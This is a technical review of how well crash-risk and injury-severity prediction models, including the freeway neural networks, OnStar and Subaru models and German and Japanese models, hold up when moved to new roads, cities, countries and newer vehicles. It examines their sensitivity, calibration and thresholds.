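Early attempts to move these models between freeways gave unpromising results. In 2011, for example, Pande, Das, Abdel-Aty and Hassan applied a model fitted on Interstate 4 in central Florida to Interstate 95. Shew, Pande and Nuworsoo (2013), in *Transferability and robustness of real-time freeway crash risk assessment*, tried freeways much closer together. They fitted models to data from 17 miles of northbound US-101 in San Jose, California, and applied them to southbound US-101 and both directions of the nearby Interstate 880. All four carriageways run through dense urban areas, and each had between 937 and 2,176 crashes over 16 months.

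The detectors were single wire loops, 0.5 to 0.8 miles apart, that reported every 30 seconds. A single loop counts vehicles and measures occupancy but can only estimate speed from an assumed vehicle length, so the researchers left speed out. They used readings from five to ten minutes before each crash. For every crash, they drew ten crash-free cases from random times and places, without matching. They selected the useful variables with a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the cases on whichever variable best separates crashes from the rest, and then trained a neural network on those variables.

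Shew and colleagues judged performance by ranking all cases by score and measuring the share of crashes in the top 30%. Random scores would put 30% of crashes there. On northbound US-101 cases held back from training, the share was 62.8% for a network using data from four detector stations and 55.8% for one using two. Every percentage published for that test is a multiple of 1/86, so the test probably included 86 crashes, in which case the two networks differed by six crashes.

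The model identified 43.7%, 48.3% and 50.7% of crashes on the neighbouring freeways, compared with 58.2% on northbound US-101, where the figure included the cases used for training. It therefore kept between half and three quarters of its advantage over chance on the new freeways. These figures are slightly too favourable, because for each freeway the researchers reported whichever of the two networks had done better there.

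They concluded that one model can serve several freeways, which is fair if the model is only used to rank risk. It would not have worked as a warning system. With ten crash-free cases per crash, flagging the riskiest 30% of cases means flagging about 28% of ordinary traffic, and on the neighbouring freeways the model would still have missed about half of the crashes.

To see where the model erred, Shew and colleagues examined the crash-free cases that scored in the top 10% for crash risk and the crashes that scored in the bottom 10%. False alarms were disproportionately common in the morning peak, and missed crashes seemed more common in the afternoon peak. The model raised many false alarms at one detector, at the interchange of US-101 with Interstates 280 and 680, and missed many crashes at two others on long straight stretches.

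The researchers suggest that drivers are more alert in the morning and when merging, though they had no data on alertness. They also suggest that afternoon queues build too fast for readings five minutes old to be useful. Sampling could explain the morning result more simply. More than 80% of all cases came from off-peak hours, so a network trained on unmatched cases could learn to associate heavy traffic with danger and overestimate the risk on busy mornings without crashes. On the straight stretches, crashes may depend on speed or driver error, which counts and occupancy don't show. The researchers recommend collecting more training data from those places, but this would help only if the readings contain signs of a coming crash.

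### Retraining on the new motorway

Man and colleagues tried to move crash predictors farther, between stretches of the M1, M4 and M6 in England that were each at least 220 kilometres long. The M1 model failed on new data, so they used transfer learning, which takes a network trained on one task and continues training it on a related one.

The M1 network had three hidden layers of 3,000 nodes each. Early layers turn raw readings into patterns, and later ones combine the patterns into a score. The researchers froze the weights in one, two or all three hidden layers and retrained the rest of the network on data from the new motorway. The number of frozen layers made little difference.

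The researchers balanced each dataset with artificial crashes from a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. One network turns random noise into artificial crash readings, and the other measures how far these are from real ones. The researchers kept the version whose output a separate classifier could barely distinguish from real crashes. The M1 training data had 180 real crashes and roughly 350,000 crash-free cases, so balancing it took almost 2,000 artificial crashes for each real one. These add no information about kinds of crash that were missing from the 180.

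After retraining, the AUC was between about 0.7 and 0.78 on the M4 and M6. It was far higher on the M1 in 2018, though the paper gives it as 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 in different places. The researchers then set each alarm threshold where sensitivity and specificity were about equal.

| Retrained for | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, 2018 | 0.12 | 95% | 95% |
| M4, 2017 | 0.028 | 70% | 72% |
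| M4, 2018 | 0.02 | 66% | 69% |
| M6, 2017 | 0.065 | 64% | 65% |
| M6, 2018 | 0.11 | 68% | 68% |

The best threshold varies sixfold, so an operator who borrowed a model and its threshold could get far too many alarms or hardly any. Man and colleagues chose each threshold on the same cases they used to measure its performance, which slightly overstates that performance. At the M1's 2017 crash rate, even a model with 95% specificity would raise over 3,000 false alarms for each true one.

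Retraining also used most of the crashes recorded on each new motorway that year, and the test cases came from the same motorway and year, so the test was very different from predicting crashes on a road with no crash records. A network trained from scratch on each motorway's own data did about as well as the transferred one, which was slightly better on four of the five datasets. Starting from the M1 model therefore brought almost no improvement when a year of local crashes was available. It might help much more when an operator has only 20 or 30 local crashes and actually needs a borrowed model. Man and colleagues leave the minimum amount of local data needed for later work to determine.

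They attribute the failure of the unchanged model partly to the length of their motorways, whose traffic and layout vary more than those of neighbouring freeways in San Jose. That could explain the results on the M4 and M6, but not on the M1 in 2018, where the road was the same and the unchanged model still had an AUC of only 0.51. The network was fitted to 180 crashes and hundreds of thousands of imitations of them, so it may have learned the peculiarities of those 180.

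Liao and Chen aimed at the shortage of local data more directly, with a method called model-agnostic meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that work well on the training roads. Meta-learning looks for starting weights that work well after a small amount of local training. The researchers cut the Californian freeways into 94 sections with 300 crashes from 2017 in each. For section i, the method takes one training step from the shared starting weights θ:

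θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the prediction error on some of the section's cases and α is the step size. The method then measures the error of θᵢ on the section's other cases and adjusts θ to reduce the sum of these errors over many sections. In the paper's tests on other freeways and on data from 2022, the method outperformed three benchmark models. The gains were largest for networks that had initially performed badly.

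### What counts as an unseen city

Studies of whole cities tend to use bigger models and more kinds of data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report good results in cities they call unseen or held out, but the papers differ in how much the model had learned about the test city beforehand.

In *ALCo-FM*, Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath (2025) divided 15 American cities into 1,771 hexagons and predicted whether each hexagon would have an accident in a given time window. Their model combines accident records, weather, census-type data and map images. It looks back one, three or six hours, looking further back when its inputs are more volatile. Its F1 score, the main measure, was 0.92 across the 15 cities. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of alarms that are true).

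The researchers kept Columbus, Portland and Oklahoma City out of the main training. They then retrained the last part of the model on each city's data for up to five passes before measuring F1 scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The paper's main text gives no score for the model before this local training, so the results don't show how much of the performance came from the other 15 cities. They do show that a city with some accident records can adapt the model with little extra training.

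The scores may also depend on balancing, which raises the share of accidents in the data. Guha Neogi and colleagues stress that the vast majority of time windows contain no accident, yet their published accuracy (0.94), precision (0.91) and sensitivity (0.93) can occur together only if between about 30% and 45% of the test cases were accidents. Either the test data had a much higher share of accidents than a real city, or the precision and sensitivity are averages over the accident and no-accident classes. In the first case, the same model would have a precision of about 15% in a city where 1 window in 100 has an accident, and roughly six of every seven alarms would be false.

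The Ozone platform (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) converts vehicle tracks from drones, roadside cameras and cars into a common format, so that a model fitted to one source can run on another. Zheng, Feng and colleagues trained a safety model on two cities and tested it on a third, rotating through the combinations. The AUC for crash risk fell from 0.86 when the model was trained and tested in the same city to 0.79 in a new city. The F1 score for identifying the type of a conflict, such as rear-end or sideswipe, fell from 0.91 to 0.83.

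Zheng and colleagues divide an AUC of 0.79 by one of 0.86 and report a "transfer efficiency" of 92%. But by the same arithmetic, random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would have an efficiency of 58%. If the ability to rank cases is measured from 0.5 upwards, the model kept 0.29 of 0.36, or about 81%. That is still a respectable result for a model with no local training, and far better than the M1 model's.

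It is harder to judge how far the result extends, because the paper does not name the three cities or give the number of cases. An average over the rotations can also hide poor performance in one city. Crashes rarely appear in recordings of this kind, and the platform can label risky moments by formula, for example when two vehicles would collide within a set time at their present speeds. If the labels in this test came from such formulas, they meant exactly the same thing in every city, unlike police crash records. The revised paper says that a common format does not remove differences in traffic behaviour, road layout or sensor quality, and that the transfer results need broader validation.

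Performance fell more when models were moved between continents without retraining. *Speaking the Same Traffic Language* (Shahin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of model on data from Florida and from Tallinn in Estonia, after converting two traffic-data standards to a common form. Accuracy reached 94% within one place, but the F1 score fell by 13% to 15% when the models were moved to the other. Departures from normal speed and unusual travel times remained informative, while the meaning of traffic flow and time of day depended on the place.

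That pattern makes sense, since a sudden slowdown is a sign of trouble on any road, whereas 1,500 vehicles an hour may be light traffic on one road and a jam on another. But Shahin and colleagues predicted traffic incidents, which can include much besides crashes, and an incident itself slows traffic. If reports reach the system a few minutes late, the predictions may have carried over so well partly because the model was detecting incidents that had already begun.

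*Calibrated and Explainable Gradient Boosting for Road Traffic Crash Severity Prediction*, a preprint from May 2026, reaches a different conclusion about time of day, finding that features describing time transferred smoothly. It predicts how severe a crash is once it has happened, using 7.0 million American records and about 1.01 million British ones. It compares three levels of adaptation: the unchanged model, the same model with recalibrated probabilities, and full retraining. The main barrier to transfer was location, because the model had memorised which small map squares had severe crashes, and a map square in Texas has no counterpart in Britain.

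The disagreement over time may come from the outcomes being predicted. When incidents happen depends on local commuting hours, while the severity of a crash may depend more on things that are similar everywhere, such as empty roads at night. A deeper problem with the comparison is that the American file grades severity by how long a crash disrupted traffic, as the preprint points out, whereas the British grade records injury. A crash that closes a freeway for hours may hurt nobody. A model moved unchanged from one country to the other therefore predicts a different outcome from the one its new users need. Recalibration can adjust how often it predicts a severe crash, but not what "severe" means.

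### Learning from ordinary driving

All these predictors need crashes to learn from, and a crash used for training can't also be used for testing. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao and colleagues train a model without crash labels. It learns from ordinary driving how much space vehicles normally keep, so the crashes can be kept for testing.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, set out the method before proposing changes to it. A neural network takes in the situation, including the vehicles' sizes, speeds and directions, and predicts a lognormal distribution of the gap s between them, meaning that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The risk score is

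1 − Φ((ln s − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is the share of normal gaps in that situation that would be wider than the present one. Suppose the typical gap in fast traffic is 20 metres and σ is 0.5. A gap of 8 metres then scores 0.97. In slow traffic where 8 metres is typical, the same gap scores 0.5.

This is attractive for a new city because the model could learn local spacing from ordinary driving, which is plentiful from the first day, without waiting for crashes. But the score measures how unusual a gap is, which only indirectly indicates danger. Li and colleagues point out that a rare arrangement of vehicles can be safe and a common one hazardous. Refitting to local traffic could make this worse, because in a city where most drivers follow too closely, the model would learn that close following is normal and give it a low score.

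Li and colleagues, writing in July 2026, therefore put some crashes and near-crashes back into training, but they use them only to rank moments by risk. They assume that a moment shortly before an impact is riskier than an earlier one in the same sequence, and that a moment from a dangerous sequence is riskier than one from a safe sequence. They also create pairs artificially, by shrinking a gap or raising the closing speed and treating the altered version as riskier. The model gives each moment a score R, and the probability it assigns to moment i being riskier than moment j is

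1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

Training raises this probability for pairs in which i is the riskier moment. It doesn't require anyone to estimate the absolute risk at a given moment, such as whether it was 20% or 60% three seconds before a crash, and one recorded crash yields many pairs.

The training data came from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles of driving in 100 instrumented cars over a year. Processing left 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones. In cross-validation within this study, the new model, which learned its scores from scratch, averaged 97.1% specificity over the range where it caught at least 90% of dangerous sequences. Jiao and colleagues' score averaged 82.8%, about the same as simpler formulas based on speed and distance. With thresholds that kept at least 90% of warnings correct, the new model's warnings came up to 4.3 seconds ahead on average, compared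 with 3.5 seconds for Jiao and colleagues' score.

For the external test, Li and colleagues used crashes from SHRP2, a much larger American study with different recording equipment, places and drivers. They used no SHRP2 data in training, and they report that the new method again did better than the older scores. This is a cleaner test of transfer to new data than the retrained city models provide.

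The evidence is weakest on false alarms. More than half of the 100-Car sequences were dangerous, whereas almost none are in real driving, so a precision of 99% in this sample is a poor guide to how often a driver would hear a needless warning. The safe sequences also exclude any braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared and everything within three seconds of a dangerous event. Firm but harmless braking is common in city traffic, and it seems the most likely situation for a false alarm.

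## An American injury-prediction model tested on newer cars in Michigan

Severity models are used after a crash. In a car with automatic crash notification, an impact hard enough to fire an airbag triggers a call over the mobile network, which sends the car's location, make and model to an emergency call centre or to a company that relays them. Advanced systems also send an estimate of the chance that someone aboard has a severe injury. Dispatchers can use that estimate to decide whether to send a helicopter or a better-equipped ambulance, and paramedics can use it to decide whether to drive past the nearest hospital to a trauma centre, which specialises in severe injuries.

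In a study for NHTSA, *Advanced Automatic Collision Notification Research Report*, Lee, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that emergency services heard of fatal crashes between 2009 and 2012 after 6 minutes on average and arrived after 16. They also found that the hazard of death was about a third higher for people taken to an ordinary hospital than for those taken to a trauma centre, after allowing for crash speed, age and belt use.

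General Motors offers the service under the name OnStar. Researchers at GM and the University of Michigan built its injury-severity model from federal crash investigations, then twice compared the model's predictions with the actual injuries of people in GM cars that crashed in Michigan. Both tests included very few seriously injured people.

### Delta-V, the Injury Severity Score and the 20% threshold

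The model's most important input is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the impact. A car that hits a solid wall at 40 mph and stops has a delta-V of 40 mph. If it hits an identical parked car instead and the two slide on together, each has a delta-V of about 20 mph.

The outcome the model predicts is an Injury Severity Score (ISS) above 15. To calculate the score, doctors take the worst injury in each of the three most severely injured body regions, square its grade on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale, and add the squares. One severe chest injury (grade 4) scores 16 on its own. A serious head injury (3), a moderate leg injury (2) and minor cuts to the face (1) together score 14. Papers on these models often write the cut-off as "15+", which in practice means 16 or more because no three squares add up to 15.

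In 2008, an expert panel convened by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended treating a 20% risk of such an injury as high. American paramedics follow a national triage scheme that starts with vital signs and visible injuries. If these don't justify a trip to a trauma centre, paramedics can still take the patient there because of a high-risk reading from the car. Of the people sent there because of a predicted risk of exactly 20%, four out of five would not need it.

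### How the OnStar model works

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = b₀ + b₁ ln(delta-V) + b₂ (all belted) + …

In 2017, Wang, Kohoyda-Inglis and colleagues published the second version of the model in *Second Generation AACN Injury Severity Prediction Algorithm*. They fitted it to crashes from 1999 to 2013 in NASS-CDS, the federal programme of in-depth crash investigations that preceded CISS. They used only vehicles from model year 2000 onwards and left out rollovers. The model estimated the chance that at least one person in a vehicle was seriously injured.

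| Input | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of delta-V | 4.040 | Doubling delta-V multiplies them by 16 |
| Everyone belted | −1.472 | Multiplied by 0.23 |
| Someone aged 55 or over | 1.179 | Multiplied by 3.3 |
| More than one impact | 0.458 | Multiplied by 1.6 |
| A female occupant | 0.231 | Multiplied by 1.3 |

The first version of the model sorted crashes into front, left, right and rear. The second replaced these categories with a smooth curve covering every angle. A driver's odds of injury are about 12 times higher when the force comes from the left, the driver's side, than in a head-on impact. They are 4 times higher when it comes from the right and about half as high when it comes from behind. If someone is in the right-hand seat, an impact from the right raises the odds by up to a further 3.8 times.

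A closely related model gives a better idea of what a 20% risk looks like. Ejima, Goto and colleagues, in *Comparison of Injury Severity Prediction Using Selected Vehicles from Real-World Crash Data*, built it for Subaru with some of the same Michigan researchers, and its delta-V coefficient is almost identical (4.049). For a belted man alone in a car that takes a single impact, their simplest version reaches 20% at these values:

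| | Under 55 | 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal impact | 45 mph | 31 mph |
| Driver's-side impact | 29 mph | 20 mph |

Age therefore matters a great deal, but the car can't measure it. An OnStar adviser has to ask who is in the car and rerun the model with the answers, which is impossible if nobody can speak.

In 2020, OnStar switched to models that make a separate prediction for each seat. In *Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, Owen, Joyner and colleagues (2022) explain that the older versions assumed there was a driver, which may not be true of an automated vehicle. An ambulance crew can also use separate predictions to see how many badly hurt people to expect and where they are sitting. In development, the front-row models had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity above 95%, so they flagged four in five of the seriously injured and fewer than one in twenty of everyone else.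 Sensitivity was lower for the second row, where there were few serious injuries to learn from.

### One more patient out of eleven

The first field test covered 924 people in 836 Michigan crashes between 2008 and 2011. Eleven of them had an Injury Severity Score (ISS) above 15. A trial published in 2015 used these crashes to test the first version of the model, and Wang and colleagues ran the second version on them in 2017.

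| | Seriously injured, flagged | Seriously injured, missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 7 | 4 | 55 | 64% | 94% |
| Second version | 8 | 3 | 61 | 73% | 93% |

The second version found one more patient than the first but raised six more false alarms. Wang and colleagues call the sensitivity, which rose from 64% to 73%, "significantly improved". *Crash Telemetry-Based Injury Severity Prediction is Equivalent to or Out-Performs Field Protocols* (2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 91% for the newer figure, and the older one is well inside that range.

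The researchers had also seen these crashes before. In the 2015 trial, the first version of the model underestimated the injury risk from impacts on the right when someone was sitting on that side, so they revised it. Testing the revised model on the same crashes shows that the change fixed this fault, but gives a poor estimate of how much it would help in other crashes.

The 2019 paper compares the model with paramedics' triage, which earlier studies had found to be 56% to 66% sensitive and 75% to 88% specific. Eleven patients are too few to show whether the model or the paramedics' triage is more sensitive. The model appears to be more specific, with an interval of 92% to 95%, though the paramedics had assessed different patients.

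### The second test, on 1,756 people

In 2023, *Field Assessment of GM/OnStar Occupant-Based Injury Severity Prediction*, by Owen, Wang and Zhang, tested the per-seat models on Michigan crashes from June 2014 to June 2021. Nearly all the vehicles were from model years 2014 to 2019, and 85% were SUVs or light trucks. The researchers had hospital records for 655 people in the front row. For the other 1,101, they had only the police officer's injury code, and they counted K (killed) or A (the most serious injury) as an ISS above 15.

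| | Seriously injured, flagged | Seriously injured, missed | False alarms | Correctly not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, hospital records | 6 | 3 | 57 | 477 |
| Passengers, hospital records | 1 | 1 | 13 | 97 |
| Drivers, police codes | 5 | 6 | 23 | 935 |
| Passengers, police codes | 2 | 0 | 5 | 125 |
| All | 14 | 10 | 98 | 1,634 |

Overall sensitivity was 58% (14 of 24) and specificity was 94%. With 24 patients, the 95% interval for sensitivity is roughly 39% to 76%, so chance alone does not easily explain the drop from 80% in development. Some of the drop might be due to police codes that overstated injuries. Four of the six missed drivers in the police-code group did not leave the scene by ambulance, and probably not all four were gravely hurt. Excluding all four would raise sensitivity to 70% (14 of 20).

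The researchers also ran the older per-vehicle model on the same crashes. It identified 12 of 25 vehicles with a seriously injured person in the front row, a sensitivity of 48%, with 50 false alarms. Owen and colleagues present the newer model's rise in sensitivity to 58% as an improvement. The newer model made two more correct identifications and about twice as many false alarms, although the models' counts are not strictly comparable because the older model's are of vehicles and the newer model's are of people.

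### Predicted risks that were too high

The same figures allow a rough check of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. The models flagged 112 people, each with a predicted risk of at least 20%, so at least 22 serious injuries would be expected if the predictions were right. Of those flagged, 14 were recorded as seriously injured, or 12.5%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 20%. If everyone's true risk had been exactly 20%, a count of 14 or fewer would occur about 3% of the time. Many of the predictions must have been above 20%, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

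Owen and colleagues describe the models' performance as strong, partly because an alarm had a positive likelihood ratio of 10. This ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, and an alarm multiplies the odds of serious injury by that amount. The panel that updated the national triage guideline in 2021 asked for only 2. In the Michigan data, about 1 person was seriously injured for every 72 who were not. Among people flagged by an alarm, it was about 1 for every 7 who were not, which is useful to a dispatcher. But the ratio, like the AUC, compares people with one another, so a model can score 10 while overstating everyone's risk.

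The first test had a similar result, with 8 of the 69 people flagged (11.6%) seriously injured. It is weaker evidence because the model predicted whether anyone in the vehicle was seriously injured, while the results count people. If one person in a car was seriously injured and another was unhurt, a correct alarm counts as one hit and one false alarm.

### Newer cars, missing records or a different delta-V

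In 2017, Wang and colleagues found fewer seriously injured people than the number and severity of the crashes implied. They suggested that the cars protected people better because they were newer on average than those in the federal data. If so, the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, and the same delta-V did less harm than before.

Newer cars protect people better, but the difference seems too small to account for the whole gap. NHTSA's *The Relationship Between Passenger Vehicle Occupant Injury Outcomes and Vehicle Age* (2020) compared model years after adjusting for belt use, point of impact, the occupant's age and other factors. The odds of severe injury were 1.15 times as high in vehicles from 1995 to 2011 as in those from 2012 to 2018 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). The vehicle's age at the time of the crash had a separate effect, multiplying the odds by up to 1.23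 for vehicles over 15 years old. Together, the two effects multiply the odds by about 1.4.

Lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 12.5% means dividing the odds by at least 1.75, a minimum that assumes nobody's predicted risk was above 20%. The comparison is rough because NHTSA used police injury codes, which blur real differences, and could not adjust for delta-V.

Missing hospital records are a less convincing explanation. If seriously injured people had gone unrecorded, the shortfall should be largest among those with only a police code, but it is smaller in that group. Police coded 7 of the 35 flagged people in that group (20%) as killed or seriously injured, while 7 of the 77 flagged people with hospital records (9.1%) had an ISS above 15. The hospital figure may be a little low because it leaves out people who died at the scene. But the 20% is probably too high, because police give code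 A to many people whose injuries doctors grade as minor or moderate. With better records, the overall figure might well fall below 12.5%.

Another possible explanation is how delta-V is measured. Federal investigators have traditionally estimated it after the crash from the crushed metal, and models learn from those reconstructions. In use, the value comes from the car's own sensors. Watson, Bonugli and Greenston (2023), in *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders*, compared reconstructions with recorder readings in 1,739 vehicles from CISS. The reconstructions were too high below about 10 mph and too low above it. They were 20% lower overall and 25% lower at 20 mph and above.

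This matters because the model is very sensitive to delta-V. If a reconstruction of 32 mph corresponds to a recorder reading of 40, the model's input is 25% higher than the value it was fitted to for that crash. With a coefficient of 4.04, this multiplies the odds by 1.25^4.04, or about 2.5, so a predicted risk of 20% would correspond to a true risk of about 9%. Watson and colleagues found an effect of similar size when they fitted injury models to both kinds of measurement. For a belted person in a frontal crash with a delta-V of 55 mph, the model fitted to reconstructions gave a 69% risk of an ISS of 16 or more, while the one fitted to recorder data gave 40%.

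Their data cover only frontal crashes and come from CISS, whereas the OnStar models learned largely from NASS-CDS. Earlier comparisons of frontal crashes in NASS-CDS found that reconstructed delta-V was 2% to 27% too low. A 13% difference in delta-V would be enough to change an estimated injury risk from 20% to 12.5%, if the per-seat models respond to delta-V as steeply as the 2017 version did.

The first field test also fits this explanation. The first OnStar model had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 98% on the federal data, compared with 64% and 94% in Michigan. Inflated delta-V values raise everybody's score, so the model catches more of the seriously injured but also raises more false alarms. Safer cars would not raise anyone's score. Wang and colleagues list more accurate measurement of crash severity as one possible reason for the higher sensitivity. However, a model with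 a true sensitivity of 40% would still catch seven or more of 11 serious cases about one time in ten, and Michigan may have had a different mix of crashes.

Of the three explanations, only the change in delta-V looks large enough to produce the gap alone, and newer cars probably add to it. Both explanations should also apply to the older per-vehicle model, yet 12 of the 62 vehicles it flagged in the 2023 test (19%) had a seriously injured person, which complicates this account slightly. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 31%.

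A constant percentage error in delta-V multiplies the odds of injury by a constant, and better protection has roughly the same effect. An engineer could therefore correct for both by dividing every prediction's odds by one number estimated from field data. A model built for Toyota already includes a correction for delta-V. Because its predictions overstate risk, OnStar has in effect been using a lower threshold than the official 20%. Correcting the predictions while keeping the 20% threshold would flag fewer people and miss more of the seriously injured.

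### The Subaru model on later crashes

Ejima and colleagues tested their model on later federal crash investigations rather than on calls from cars that were using it. They fitted four versions to 7,351 NASS-CDS cases from 1999 to 2015, which covered vehicles of any make with the body types that Subaru sells. The versions differed in how they handled crash direction and whether they accounted for a front passenger. The researchers compared the AUC in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the same data, with the AUC on 1,163 CISS cases from 2017 to 2019.

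| Version | Cross-validation, 1999–2015 | CISS, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Four directions | 0.854 | 0.817 |
| Four directions, with passenger | 0.862 | 0.828 |
| Smooth curve, with passenger (1) | 0.847 | 0.831 |
| Smooth curve, with passenger (2) | 0.856 | 0.828 |

The losses are modest, between about 0.02 and 0.04. The version that did worst in cross-validation did best on the later crashes, so cross-validation didn't help in choosing a version, although the differences are small enough to be chance. At the 20% threshold, the sensitivity of the version that did best in cross-validation fell from 45% to 38%.

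The drop cannot all be attributed to newer cars, because CISS also uses a different sampling design and a newer edition of the injury scale. In the older data, vehicles with a seriously injured occupant had an average delta-V of 29.0 mph, against 20.4 mph for the rest. In CISS the averages were 23.7 and 20.7 mph, so delta-V separated the two groups much less clearly. Better protection does not obviously explain why serious injuries would happen in milder crashes. The share of serious cases that were rear impacts also rose, from 4% to 18%. Each CISS case represents many crashes nationally, so a few unusual cases could have produced both changes.

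### Lowering the threshold

The 20% threshold misses many seriously injured people even when the predictions are accurate. The American College of Surgeons advises sending no more than 5% of such patients to a lower-level hospital, and accepts that 25% to 35% of patients without severe injuries will go to a trauma centre. Lee and colleagues fitted their own model to NASS-CDS to see which threshold would come close to these rates, and Owen and colleagues tried lower thresholds on the Michigan crashes.

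| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA model, federal data | 20% | 26% | 99% |
| | 2% | about 90% | about 65% |
| | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| OnStar, Michigan | 20% | 58% | 94% |
| | 5% | 79% | 78% |

In Michigan, lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% halved the number of missed patients from 10 to 5 but raised false alarms from about 100 to 379, or about 56 more for each extra patient found. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances and trauma beds are available locally. Owen and colleagues point out that emergency services are already short of resources, and that nobody in the United States yet has enough linked data to measure whether the predictions improve patients' outcomes.

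Some patients would be missed at any sensible threshold, because delta-V carries almost no information about injuries like theirs. Owen and colleagues examined the four missed cases that had hospital records and found unusual circumstances in three. An 86-year-old who died had a predicted risk of 19.4%, just under the threshold. But the predicted risk was only 0.4% for a 60-year-old who apparently fell ill before crashing, and 0.5% for a 42-year-old struck by an object that came through the windscreen.

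The official estimate of benefits assumes a much more sensitive model than the one tested in Michigan. US DOT's *NHTSA Analysis Estimates that Vehicles Equipped with Advanced Automatic Collision Notification* (2021) estimates that the technology could reduce deaths by 1.6% to 3.3% a year. Part of that reduction comes from faster calls for help, which need no injury model. For the part that comes from sending people to the right hospital, Lee and colleagues assumed a sensitivity of 90%, which their own model reached only at a threshold of about 2%.

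## Injury prediction carried to Germany and Japan, and the standard that followed

General Motors fitted the OnStar model to American crashes and used it in American cars. From 2007, BMW offered injury prediction in Germany with a similar model called URGENCY, which it had developed with injury researchers in Miami from American national crash statistics and its own data. The US Department of Transportation's *Enhanced Automatic Collision Notification System* (2011) reports a sensitivity of 75.9% for URGENCY among people with an injury of grade 3 or higher, but does not separate German crashes from American ones.

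Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gave the system an award. According to Euro NCAP's *BMW Assist Advanced eCall* (2010), the assessors used crash tests to check that the hardware survived an impact and called for help, and noted the severity the system predicted in each test. They also tried the connection in areas with weak mobile coverage. The listed checks do not include comparing predicted severity with the injuries of people in real European crashes.

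Lubbe and Kiuchi, two Toyota researchers, noted in *Injury Estimation for Advanced Automatic Collision Notification (AACN) in Germany* that it was unclear whether American or Japanese findings applied to Germany. They built a German model and compared it with two Japanese ones on German crashes. They could not compare an American model directly, because the one they considered made predictions for vehicles and theirs made them for people. Their study is therefore good evidence about moving a model between countries, but it does not answer the question about BMW's algorithm.

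### The German model

The data came from GIDAS, Germany's in-depth crash database. Its teams in Dresden and Hannover investigate about 2,000 crashes a year and reconstruct each one (Schubert, Unger and colleagues, *Creation and Validation of Injury Severity Prediction Models*). Lubbe and Kiuchi selected front-seat occupants over the age of 15 from crashes between 2003 and 2012, in cars registered after 2000. The 1,942 people with odd case numbers formed the training set, and the 2,048 with even numbers formed the validation set. Only 52 people in the training set and 41 in the validation set had an Injury Severity Score above 15.

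The researchers started with a long list of inputs, including age, sex, height and weight, and removed the least significant one at a time. The best model gives the risk R of a severe injury as

R = Φ(−2.912 + 0.040v − 0.708 belt + 0.375 multiple + 0.512 near + 0.923 far)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and v is delta-V in km/h. The other inputs are 1 if they apply and 0 if not: a fastened belt, more than one impact, an impact on the person's own side of the car, and an impact on the far side.

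For a belted person in a single frontal crash with a delta-V of 50 km/h (31 mph), the sum is −2.912 + 2.000 − 0.708 = −1.620, which gives a risk of 5%. Without the belt, the sum is −0.912 and the risk is 18%. At the same delta-V, a belted person's risk is 13% in a near-side impact and 24% in a far-side impact.

For frontal crashes, these figures are close to American ones. The German model reaches a 20% risk for a belted person at 43 mph, and the American-data model that Ejima and colleagues built for Subaru reaches it at 45 mph for a belted man under 55. The figures for side impacts differ more. The Subaru model gives a lone driver a higher risk when the impact is on the driver's side, as expected, because the door there can be pushed into the driver. Lubbe and Kiuchi note that the difference between the two sides in their own data could be chance. They also suggest that side airbags may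 have reduced near-side injuries, and that more of the far-side impacts came at an angle from the front.

German medical guidance accepts missing up to 10% of the severely injured and raising false alarms for up to 50% of everyone else. A threshold of 2% did best against those targets in the training set. Its sensitivity in the validation set was 90% and its specificity 76%, with 12 false alarms for each true one. The two sets were split by odd and even numbers, which works much like a random split, so this is not an external validation.

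### Two Japanese models on German crashes

Yoshida and colleagues had fitted their models to about 5.1 million Japanese records. Their base model uses only banded delta-V and the direction of impact, and their full model adds belt use, multiple impacts and age. Lubbe and Kiuchi kept the Japanese coefficients but chose a new threshold for each model using the German training data.

| Model | Threshold | Severely injured, flagged | Severely injured, missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
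|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2% | 35 | 4 | 422 | 90% | 76% |
| Japanese base | 1.3% | 48 | 4 | 690 | 92% | 62% |
| Japanese full | 1.3% | 40 | 9 | 583 | 82% | 66% |

The German model's advantage in specificity is well supported, because each specificity figure is based on more than 1,700 people without severe injuries. The sensitivities are much less certain, with 95% intervals of roughly 76% to 96% for the German model, 82% to 97% for the Japanese base model and 69% to 90% for the full Japanese model.

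Lubbe and Kiuchi describe all three rows as validation-set results, but that set had only 41 severely injured people, and the Japanese rows contain 52 and 49. The training set had 52, so the Japanese figures probably come from there. This hardly changes the comparison, since the German model scored 92% and 75% on the training set, but it means the researchers probably chose the Japanese models' thresholds on the same people they used to test them.

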